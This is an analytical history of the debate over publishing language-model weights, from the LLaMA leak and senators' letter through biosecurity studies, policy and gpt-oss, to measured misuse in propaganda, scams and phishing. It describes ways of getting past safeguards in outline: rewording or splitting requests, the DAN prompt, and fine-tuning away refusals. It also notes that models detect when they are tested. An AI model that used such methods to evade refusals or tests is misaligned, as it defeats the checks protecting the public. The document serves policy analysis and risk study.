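On malware, phishing and fraud, the senators cited *ChatGPT* (2023), a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol's experts on organised crime, terrorism and cybercrime had tried in workshops to get criminal help from ChatGPT. They often succeeded by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. They also noted that everything ChatGPT told them was freely available on the internet, although ChatGPT made it quicker to find and understand.

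The senators wrote that people had misused ChatGPT "to create malware and phishing campaigns". Europol stated that criminals had quickly exploited ChatGPT for malware, but the case it described was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point. Narayanan and Kapoor had separately updated their post to acknowledge reports of criminals experimenting with ChatGPT for malware. Europol also described how criminals could use ChatGPT for phishing, such as by writing convincing English without knowing much of it, but it reported no actual campaign.

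The forecast was reasonable and bears on the dispute over spam. Europol pointed out that bad grammar had helped people recognise mass-produced scams. If a model removes the mistakes, a scammer may fool more people without sending more messages.

However, the report gives only mixed support for keeping weights private. Europol's experts had found criminal uses for GPT-3.5, and every one still worked when they tried it on the newer GPT-4. The senators acknowledged that ChatGPT was a closed model and argued that its owner could at least respond to abuse. Europol's report partly supports this argument. Users had circulated a long prompt known as DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which made ChatGPT ignore its rules. OpenAI quickly blocked it and people wrote new versions, but none of them worked by the time Europol finished its report. Nobody could have fixed the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers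 in this way.

The example about children was also a failure by a company that had kept its weights private. The senators took it from a Vice article on what ChatGPT wrote when a user asked it for sexual scenarios.

### The three cases that involved LLaMA

The senators reported that ChatGPT refused to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA wrote it. They gave no source, but the claim is believable because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything. The *LLaMA Model Card* warned that the model had not been trained on human feedback and so could produce toxic or false text.

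The comparison shows that ChatGPT had a safeguard LLaMA lacked, but it is much weaker evidence about marginal risk. Anyone can write that note in two minutes, and Europol's findings suggest that a user could have got it from ChatGPT by leaving out the word "pretending". The senators gave no example of LLaMA writing such notes in bulk or answering the parents who wrote back.

They also wrote that people had used LLaMA to "automate conversations on Tinder", citing Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*. Ortega had opened a channel on his Discord server where the bot wrote profiles and opening lines on request, such as "Hey, I like your dog." Users had to copy each message into Tinder by hand, so the conversations weren't automated yet, though Ortega said that was only a matter of time. Vice's reporters found that GPT-4, which OpenAI kept on its own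 servers, also wrote Tinder profiles on request, and wrote better ones.

This is weak evidence of crime. But the senators could have pointed out that the men in that channel wanted a machine to keep a stranger talking, which is also most of what a romance scammer does and is close to the personalised conversation that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

The last case was Alpaca. The senators wrote that Stanford had taken it down "over providing incorrect information and troubling responses", and cited Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to 'Hallucinations' and Rising Costs*. Stanford closed the public demo on 21 March, but the code stayed online. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) quotes the team's reasons as hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The senators were therefore partly right about why the demo closed, but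 they left out the hosting costs. The closure, like Meta's closure of the Galactica demo, was an example of control working. The senators did not mention the $600 recipe, which was more worrying than the problems with the demo.

Three months after the leak, two senators looking for harm from LLaMA had found only a note written as if from someone's son, some chat-up lines and a demo that its makers had taken offline. This fits what Narayanan and Kapoor had expected, but it is weak confirmation because the senators seem to have relied mainly on press reports, and a capable fraudster would have avoided press attention.

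### Where the senators had a case

The senators' best argument did not depend on these examples. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it after discovering abuse, but Meta could not correct the copies of LLaMA that people had already downloaded. If there was a reasonable chance of serious misuse, Meta should have considered it before releasing the model.

The senators accused Meta of failing to carry out "any meaningful risk assessment" and of appearing not to have considered the ethics of public release. Taken broadly, this was unfair. The model card has a section on ethics, lists generating misinformation as a risk, and warns against building products on LLaMA without further checks. Touvron and colleagues tested the largest version for stereotypes, on which it did slightly better than GPT-3, and for toxicity. They found that asking LLaMA 65B to be polite and respectful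 raised its average toxicity score from 0.128 to 0.141 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also admitted that such tests were not enough to understand the risks fully.

But all of this concerned what the model might write. Neither document discusses what would happen if the weights reached people Meta had not approved, or how a spammer might use them. The senators were right on the narrower charge, and the omission is odd for a company that fights spam on its own social networks every day. OpenAI had said more about misuse when it released GPT-2, a far weaker model.

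The senators also thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread. Solaiman had just called gating downloads technically unreliable, and Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the previous summer. Vice described LLaMA as the first proprietary model to leak from a major technology company, so Meta had some reason to hope that a method it had used before would prevent a leak. But the method offered little protection once thousands of people had the file.

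The senators did not ask Meta to stop publishing models. They devoted a paragraph to the benefits of openness, including outside testing, competition and less dominance by a few corporations, and accepted that a full model allows research that GPT-4 does not. EFF had made similar points against OpenAI in 2019. The senators then asked Meta nine questions, including how many researchers it had approved, whether it had considered an API instead, and whether it had a rule for deciding that a model was too capable to publish.

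The senators also asked what Meta had done to track the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam on its own platforms. Few organisations were better placed to find out, since Meta had both the model and the posts it was removing from Facebook and Instagram. In March, Narayanan and Kapoor had asked social media companies for such studies. The public would have learned more about the danger from an answer with figures than from the senators' six examples.

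The senators asked Meta to reply by 15 June. Meta did not become more cautious about releasing weights. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, it publicly released those of Llama 2 itself. Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that a more open ecosystem would unlock more progress (Fortune, 2023).

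## June 2023 to 2025: biological weapons become the main argument

In June 2023, the month of the senators' letter about LLaMA, researchers published two papers on whether language models could help people misuse biology. Seven weeks after the letter, the same two senators heard the head of an AI company warn of biological attacks. By the end of October, researchers had argued against publishing weights because of biological risks alone, and President Joe Biden had included biological weapons in the federal definition of a dangerous model.

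The worry predated those papers by a few months. The AI company Anthropic began studying the biological risk from language models around the start of 2023. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, raised similar concerns in the Senate on 8 March, five days after LLaMA leaked.

### A classroom exercise at MIT

The better-known of the June papers, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), came out of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It describes how three groups of three or four people with no background in the life sciences spent an hour asking chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, several other companies' chatbots and some open models. The chatbots named four viruses and pointed the groups to published laboratory methods. Two groups got past occasional refusals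 with tricks they had found online. The third group said it was worried about laboratory accidents, and the chatbots did not refuse any of its requests.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make such viruses widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. But they wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a novice through reliably causing a pandemic, and they called their work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added. In the other June paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) called it an open question whether current models taught dangerous subjects better than search engines. Sandbrink thought they had the potential to, because a model can combine many sources and raise points that a novice would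 not know to ask about.

The exercise gave little direct support for withholding weights, and Soice and colleagues did not ask developers to do so. Most of the chatbots they named were closed, and the owners' control had not stopped the students. Soice and colleagues instead proposed that outside experts test every model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it, that developers leave the most dangerous research out of the training text, and that companies that make DNA screen every order. They estimated that leaving out under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would remove nearly all of the risk.

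Leaving the papers out of the training data could also make an open model safer, because removing its refusals alone would not give it knowledge it never had. A determined user could still fine-tune the model on the missing papers. The size threshold for testing was already out of date, since LLaMA 65B was stronger than GPT-3 but smaller, and would not have been tested.

### The hearing of 25 July 2023

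Senators Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearing a week after Meta released Llama 2. Their witnesses were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks included misinformation, propaganda, bias and threats to privacy. He expected that in two to three years AI would be good enough at science for people to misuse it for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. He thought people might later lose control of AI systems altogether.

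He asked the senators to concentrate on the middle period. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that current models could supply some of the specialised knowledge an attacker would need and could not find on Google or in textbooks, though "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it. He wanted tests for biological and other national-security risks to have top priority because of "the mix of imminence and severity of threat". He said the government "could also" require tests for misinformation.

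The senators had to take much of this on trust, because Amodei described Anthropic's findings only in outline, though he offered the senators private briefings. This was a defensible way to handle dangerous information, but it meant outside researchers could not check the findings. Anthropic also offered its model without publishing the weights, so it stood to gain from limits on competitors who published theirs. But the tests Amodei wanted would have applied to Anthropic's models as well.

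His position on open models was milder than his warning. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that he was not sure he objected to those models. He objected to where such releases were heading, so his argument, unlike OpenAI's in 2019, was about models that nobody had built yet.

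The senators and witnesses also spent much of the same afternoon on older fears. Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election, and all three witnesses talked about disinformation. Russell said someone could have a model write propaganda tailored to a particular person, and then "do that for a million people before lunch". Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about scammers who imitate a granddaughter's voice to get money.

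Bengio linked disinformation to the release of model weights. He said that anyone could take a public model and cheaply train it to behave like a troll, and that governments could immediately stop the release of more large models. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2019 about much weaker models.

When Blumenthal turned to LLaMA near the end, his example of abuse was sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. Bengio raised the larger dangers of biological weapons and cyberattacks, and repeated his colleague Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets. These comparisons assume much of what the witnesses needed to show. Uranium is the scarce ingredient of a bomb, while a language model supplies information to someone who still needs materials, equipment and practical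 skill. In 2023 nobody had established that a lack of information was what held such people back.

### A study aimed at weights

In October 2023, several of the MIT researchers made the argument about weights explicit in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The paper described an experiment in which 17 people, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level, each had one to three hours to plan how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. The researchers chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to it, which made the exercise less risky.

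The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, each with 70 billion weights. One was Meta's chatbot, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. A developer had fine-tuned the other, which the researchers called "Spicy", to answer everything.

Gopal and colleagues told participants to say in every question that they intended to kill people, although a real attacker would lie about this. They wanted to know what would happen if a future developer built perfect safeguards and then published the weights. Current safeguards often miss a disguised request but catch a blatant one, so blatant requests made Llama 2 behave roughly as a perfectly safeguarded model would.

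Meta's version almost always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more helpful. None of them got all the information they needed, though one came very close. The model's invented facts and references wasted a lot of their time.

Removing the refusals had cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train the original model would cost $3 million to $6 million, or 15,000 to 30,000 times as much. An attacker without the money to train such a model could therefore easily afford to remove its refusals. Within two days of Llama 2's release, people had published uncensored copies of its smallest version.

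The study gives good evidence for half of its argument, that a developer cannot rely on refusals once the weights are public. It gives much less evidence of how dangerous the model was without refusals. Both groups of answers came from Llama 2, and the researchers had no comparison group that used only the internet. The experiment therefore measured the effect of the refusals, not how much the model helped beyond a search engine.

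Gopal and colleagues replied that they had never claimed the information was secret. They argued that a model makes a difficult subject easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks feasible. That is plausible, but without a comparison group, their study could not measure the size of the effect. They also found that a user who worked hard enough could trick Meta's version into giving the same help. A company that ran the model on its own servers would have had a chance to notice such attempts.

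They conceded that openly releasing current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but predicted that releasing future ones would. They proposed a law on liability and insurance, loosely based on the rules for nuclear power stations. A developer who published weights, or failed to prevent a leak, would have to pay for any catastrophe that followed, whoever caused it. The law would have applied to Meta's loss of LLaMA, but only for damage above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of the deaths from Covid-19. Ordinary spam, fraud and harassment, which had been central to the case for withholding weights in 2019, would have fallen far below that threshold.

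### Biden's definition of a dangerous model

Biden signed an order on AI on 30 October 2023. The text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of how a model might do so:

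- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software;
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. That fits what Gopal and colleagues had found about fine-tuning.

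The three examples do not include fraud or disinformation, although the words "such as" before them left room for other dangers. Both appear in the order's first paragraph, among the societal harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen. Biden proposed remedies for these that did not depend on who held the weights. The government would help develop labels for machine-made content and enforce existing consumer-protection law against fraud. The drafters thus treated biological weapons as a reason to watch the model itself, whereas for fraud they focused on what people did with it. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, would have been much too small to meet the definition.

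The order also required the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of publishing weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024, concluding that the government should not restrict open weights at that time but should collect evidence and stay ready to act. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The US government did not require developers to keep weights private, although biological weapons had become the main argument for doing so.

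### Severity, and what had changed since 2019

Those who made the new argument mostly pointed to the size of the harm. Amodei cited severity in his testimony, and Soice and colleagues noted that Covid-19 had killed at least 20 million people. Even a small probability of that many deaths matters. If publishing a model added a one in 100,000 chance each year of an equally deadly pandemic, then on average 200 more people would die each year.

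The severity of a predicted harm also affects how much people can learn from a period without reported incidents. If a release causes 1,000 frauds in a year, and investigators have a 1% chance of tracing each one to the model, the chance that they trace none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A year without a single report would therefore be strong evidence that the forecast of 1,000 frauds was wrong. If the release instead creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.99⁵, or about 95%, so those five years would be almost no evidence about whether the danger was real.

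This helps to explain why the argument about biological weapons could remain persuasive without an actual attack, while the argument about spam became less convincing each time a predicted wave failed to arrive. It is also a weakness, because the conclusion depends on a probability that nobody can observe. If the estimate of that probability is a hundred times too high, the estimate of expected harm is too.

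Biological weapons became the main argument in 2023 partly because language models had improved. GPT-2 wrote badly about technical subjects, but the students at MIT had GPT-4, which could explain a laboratory method and answer questions about it. The severity of pandemics cannot explain the timing by itself, since they were just as deadly in 2019, when OpenAI mentioned biotechnology only as a field with experience of deciding what to publish. Hugh Zhang had argued that year that the public should have deceptive technologies but never sufficiently dangerous destructive ones. By 2023, people had some reason to ask whether a language model might belong in the second category.

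Severity and better models together fit the timing well. They also match the reasons that Amodei, Bengio and the MIT researchers gave.

### Whether biology was easier to measure

A developer can test a model's knowledge of biology before release, but the harm from disinformation depends on what happens afterwards, including who posts the text, how many people see it and whether they believe it. A company that wants a rule for deciding when to release a model's weights might therefore prefer to base it on tests of biological knowledge.

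The order of events counts against this explanation. The public evidence in 2023 was a classroom exercise and an experiment with no comparison group, and Amodei told the senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. RAND and OpenAI did not publish their studies comparing language models with the internet alone until January 2024. The experiments on disinformation were better at that point, because researchers had been measuring the persuasiveness of machine-written text since 2019.

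The fact that biological knowledge can be tested probably did more to keep biology prominent once companies began writing formal rules for releases. A test score is only indirect evidence about an attack, though, because an attack also takes practical work that no exam covers. More recently, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

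### Marginal risk did not favour biology

Another possible explanation is that people applied the test of marginal risk, found that language models added little to spam and disinformation, and moved on to a danger to which the models added more. Kapoor and colleagues published their six-step version of this test in February 2024, too late to have caused the change. They applied it to seven earlier studies, including Gopal and colleagues' study and Musser's analysis of the cost of influence operations.

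| Step | Disinformation (Musser) | Biology (Gopal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Clear | Clear |
| Describe the risk without open models | Partial | Absent |
| Describe existing defences | Absent | Partial |
| Give evidence of added risk | Absent | Absent |
| Ask how easily defenders could adapt | Partial | Absent |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Clear | Absent |

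Neither study gave evidence of added risk, and the biology study skipped more of the other steps. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that a study with a gap was not necessarily wrong, but could not by itself show that open models had increased the danger. Musser had shown that models could make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that it would work or get past a platform's defences. Gopal and colleagues had not compared their model with the internet or examined how well controls on laboratory materials worked.

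Kapoor and colleagues also cited the RAND and OpenAI studies of January 2024. Both found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those results applied to the models of the time, so they did not refute Amodei's forecast for 2025 or 2026. But they show that biology became the main argument without having the stronger evidence of present danger. Only one of the seven studies, on sexual images of children, covered all six steps.

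A looser version of the explanation is more convincing. By the middle of 2023, anyone could download BLOOM or a leaked copy of LLaMA, so another open model would have added little to what spammers could already do. No public model was yet much help to someone planning a biological attack, but the next one might be. Biological weapons were therefore a stronger argument against future releases. Amodei's distinction between current and future open models fits this reasoning. Bengio's position does not, because he still wanted to stop new releases on account of trolls.

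### The dispute over policing speech

Disinformation was an awkward subject in US politics because any plan to limit it raises the question of who decides what is false. At the hearing, Russell proposed standards for labelling content and checking facts, then added that he was "absolutely not talking about a Ministry of Truth", the propaganda department in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He used the phrase again when Klobuchar asked about fake videos of politicians. Blumenthal said he wanted action on deepfakes without censorship, and didn't want a Ministry of Truth either.

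Nobody at the hearing had to give a similar reassurance about preventing pandemics, so a politician who wanted support from both parties could find biological weapons an easier subject. The senators had already left disinformation out of the list of dangers in their June letter.

That is suggestive, but little else supports the idea that senators or witnesses turned to biology to avoid an argument about speech. None of them said they had. Hawley, the subcommittee's leading Republican, raised political misinformation himself. He asked Amodei to imagine a company combining a language model with the records of millions of voters, and he objected to the power of large companies. Anthropic had also started its biology work months before the hearing, and it did not need votes from both parties to do so.

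The change was under way by the summer of 2023, so later political events cannot explain why it began. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, more than a year after the order had left disinformation out of the three examples in its definition. His return to office may have made companies and officials less willing to talk about disinformation, which could have helped the change last. The security argument outlived the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that again treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools and expands voluntary oversight of them on national-security grounds.

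### Persuasion stays on OpenAI's list

OpenAI kept some of its earlier concerns as it added new ones. In a March 2024 comment to NTIA on open weights, it described its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for assessing catastrophic risks. It listed four areas it tested: cybersecurity, models acting on their own, "individualized persuasion", and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and said it would not release a model with a high rating unless it could reduce the risk to medium.

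Persuasion is close to what Russell had described to the senators and what OpenAI had feared in 2019. Its place on the list shows that OpenAI still thought a model might one day influence people well enough to cause a catastrophe. This fear was narrower than a fear of fake news in general, since an ordinary misleading article would hardly be catastrophic.

OpenAI gave persuasion much less attention in the rest of the comment. Its examples of how society could prepare for stronger models were protecting infrastructure from cyberattack, screening DNA orders and detecting disease outbreaks. It also described its concerns about GPT-2 differently than it had in 2019, when it listed misleading news first among the misuses it could imagine. In 2024, it recalled having been unsure whether people could use GPT-2 for "malicious purposes such as phishing email generation", and mentioned neither fake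 news nor disinformation.

OpenAI acknowledged that its study of GPT-4 had found no significant marginal risk that the model would help people create biological threats. It said it could not rule out catastrophic risks from future models, but was not certain they were imminent. It also said that if a future model proved very dangerous, society might need better protections before anyone could safely publish the model's weights.

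### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* that OpenAI had delayed them several times for further safety testing and refinement.

This time OpenAI's own researchers acted as the attackers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattack. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cyberattack, they used competition exercises in which the player has to break into a computer system. The method addressed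 the problem Gopal and colleagues had raised, because it measured what the model could do after the kind of changes an attacker might make.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares gpt-oss-120b with other developers' open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them, and said the results contributed to the decision to publish.

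| | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest version | 1.5 billion weights | About 120 billion weights |
| Release | Four versions over nine months | Two versions on the same day |
| Misuse that OpenAI stressed or tested for | Fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattack |
| Who fine-tuned it to do harm | Middlebury's researchers, on extremist writings | OpenAI, on biology tasks and hacking exercises |
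| Main comparison | Smaller versions of GPT-2 | o3 and other open models |
| Evidence in favour of release | Little visible misuse; a small gain in credibility | Below "High"; similar open models already public |

In 2025, OpenAI came much closer to assessing marginal risk, because it compared gpt-oss with models that attackers could already download from other developers. That is a better baseline than its own smaller models, though small increases in risk can still add up from one release to the next.

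The worst-case tests did not cover spam, fraud or persuasion, even though gpt-oss was far more capable than GPT-2. This is defensible by the reasoning OpenAI applied to biology, because by 2025 spammers could choose from many other open models. But it also means the two releases are not evidence that OpenAI tested the fears of 2019 on a strong model and found them groundless.

OpenAI was also clearer than in 2019 about what would stop a release. It asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to the "High" level. In a 2024 comment, OpenAI had said that its rules required a model at that level to have safeguards strong enough to reduce the risk before release. It had also acknowledged there that people with the weights could often remove such safeguards.

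## 2024 to 2026: which feared harms came, and how the GPT-2 decision is judged

People now use language models for all four misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. By the time OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, other researchers had begun to measure some of these misuses in real inboxes and on propaganda sites. The evidence is much better for spam than for harassment.

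### A propaganda site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the website DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. Its operators had started using AI tools partway through the site's life. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after the change, which nobody could have done in 2019. The study covered nearly 23,000 articles, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and found that the operators doubled their output while the articles stayed as persuasive as before.

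This fits Micah Musser's 2023 calculation that a language model mainly makes propaganda cheaper to write. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that the operators were expanding for another reason, such as a bigger budget. Publishing twice as many articles also does not necessarily double the readership.

### CopyCop and its own copies of Llama

The clearest case of propagandists using open weights is CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites. The security company Recorded Future reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the network set up more than 300 sites between January and September 2025. The company thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

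Recorded Future concluded that the network very likely writes articles with a version of Meta's Llama 3 altered to remove its refusals, running on the network's own servers. Some of the evidence comes from Dougan, who complained at a round table in Moscow in January 2025 that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and mentioned an "uncensored" Llama. A French television interview showed a script on his screen that called Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. One of the fake American sites also published an article containing the model's disclaimer that it could only rewrite the text using information up to January 2023.

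It is less certain which version the network uses. Recorded Future named two candidates, each with 8 billion weights, because they were the most popular uncensored versions and roughly matched that date. A model of that size can run on a high-end gaming graphics card.

With open weights, no American company could read Dougan's prompts or close his account. He could also adapt the model, and he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune it on. But Recorded Future thinks removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would explain why the model's requests for clarification kept appearing in published articles.

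Most of the machine-written articles are filler that makes a fake newspaper look like a working one until the network needs it to publish an invented scandal, often with a deepfake video of a supposed whistleblower. Of 35 sites aimed at American readers, only six had carried such original stories or come up on social media. In June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* had reported that the network's new AI-written content got little or no amplification on social media. The invented scandals spread much more widely because friendly influencers pass them on. Open weights probably helped CopyCop run more sites in more languages, including Swahili and Turkish, but the network would have few readers without the scandals and the influencers.

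### Six tweets from one prompt

OpenAI can see how propagandists use a closed service, and one case in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. Six accounts on X then posted one each. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

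The same model had written all six tweets at the same time, so the difference probably came from the accounts. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but they support the argument from the LLaMA dispute that propagandists have more trouble finding readers than producing text.

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published. The scale runs from 1 to 6, and a 1 means that an operation stays on one platform and does not spread.

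| Operation | OpenAI's report | Rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon; Tech and Tariffs (China) | June 2026 | 1 | Most posts got little or no response |
| Fish Food (Russia, the Rybar case) | February 2026 | High 3 | Spread widely on social media but not to mainstream news |
| No Bell | February 2026 | Low 4 | Placed articles on African news sites |
| Dark Clark (Russia); Bogus Bylines (Iran) | October 2026 | 4 and 5 | Used a fake research centre and invented journalists |

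Several other operations had tiny audiences. OpenAI (2025) reported that Newstop Africa's main X account had 172 followers and that none of its posts had more than four retweets. The two Chinese operations in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) tried to turn Americans against data centres and tariffs, but hardly anyone responded. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), a fake Israeli think tank that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia also reached few people.

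The two operations described in OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, did better. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that they were the first OpenAI considered high-impact. Neither depended only on large amounts of machine-written text. The Russian operators hired people in Latin America to do research for their fake centre, and much of what it published was these employees' own work, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators posted comments in bulk, but they also placed articles in real news outlets under the names of journalists who did not exist.

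These operators had few readers of their own, so they placed articles in publications that already had an audience. AI may have helped, since an editor is more likely to accept a stranger's article if it is fluent. If so, Arvind Narayanan's 2023 claim that AI had not made it any easier to reach an audience needs some qualification.

All of these groups used ChatGPT, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the operations, but it did let OpenAI find the groups and close their accounts. Refusals are a less dependable defence. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models from eight providers to help with authoritarian states' influence operations, wording the requests in four ways. Most models helped at least some of the time. Models that resisted these requests more also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer that makes its model stricter may lose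 honest customers.

### Romance scams and false lawyers

The cases of fraud and impersonation that OpenAI described in February 2026 also involved its closed models. One was a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. Advertisements for a fake dating agency led them to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, the scammers kept up the romance and pressed each man to pay for a series of "missions", partly through automated messages and partly through people using ChatGPT. The gang also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to write daily reports with estimates of how much it could take from each victim at the end.

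Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had suggested in 2023 that personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models. At the time, the senators' closest example was a Discord bot that wrote opening messages for Tinder. The Cambodian gang had since built a business around personalised conversation, with separate departments.

A second group pretended to be lawyers who could recover money for victims of other scams. It made a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and ran a website that imitated the FBI's complaints centre. It used ChatGPT most often to translate messages, sometimes asking for the style of an American lawyer. The FBI issued a public warning about the scam.

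Based on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, OpenAI thought the romance scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not check this estimate. Romance scams are much older than AI, and a gang with several departments could presumably have hired translators instead of using ChatGPT. OpenAI also thought that how a scam reaches its targets, such as through well-aimed advertisements, plays a significant part in its success however much AI it uses. There is good evidence that fraudsters use closed models, but these cases do not show how much more they steal as a result.

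### Half of all spam

Spam is easier to measure because companies that filter email can keep the messages they catch. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected. They estimated that by April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam. This was the first academic study to measure AI's part in spam and phishing, according to Wang (2025) in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*.

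The researchers had to deal with false alarms, which had limited OpenAI's detector in 2019. They assumed that people wrote practically all email sent before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They could therefore count as a false alarm any older email that a detector flagged, and measure how often it mistook human writing for AI writing.

In an invented example, a detector flags 2% of the old spam and 52% of the new. If it never misses a machine-written email, the machine-written share of the new spam is (0.52 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or 51%. If it misses some, the true share is higher. All three detectors the researchers tried showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's launch.

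The study cannot show when machine-written spam began, because if some spammers were already using GPT-2 or GPT-J in 2021, the researchers would have counted their emails as false alarms. It also does not show whether spammers use open or closed models, and its sample leaves out any email that got past Barracuda.

More importantly, the figure measures the share of spam that models write, not whether people receive more spam or fall for it more often. The attackers seem to use models to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, was not worried about this as long as the spam remained text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*). His view is plausible for ordinary spam, which takes little writing.

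The researchers found a much lower share, about 14%, for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. Perhaps these fraudsters send so few emails that they can easily write their own. OpenAI's 2019 forecast therefore came true most fully for the type of email that depends least on good writing.

### A phishing test with open models

A model can help more when each recipient needs a different message. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested this on all 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular anti-phishing training. They searched the web using each person's email address, then used one language model to turn the results into a short profile and another to write an email based on that profile, such as an invitation to a conference in the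 person's field.

| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked the link | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by a model | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0% because they divided by emails sent in that row but by emails delivered in the others. They conclude that personalisation by a model almost tripled the click rate.

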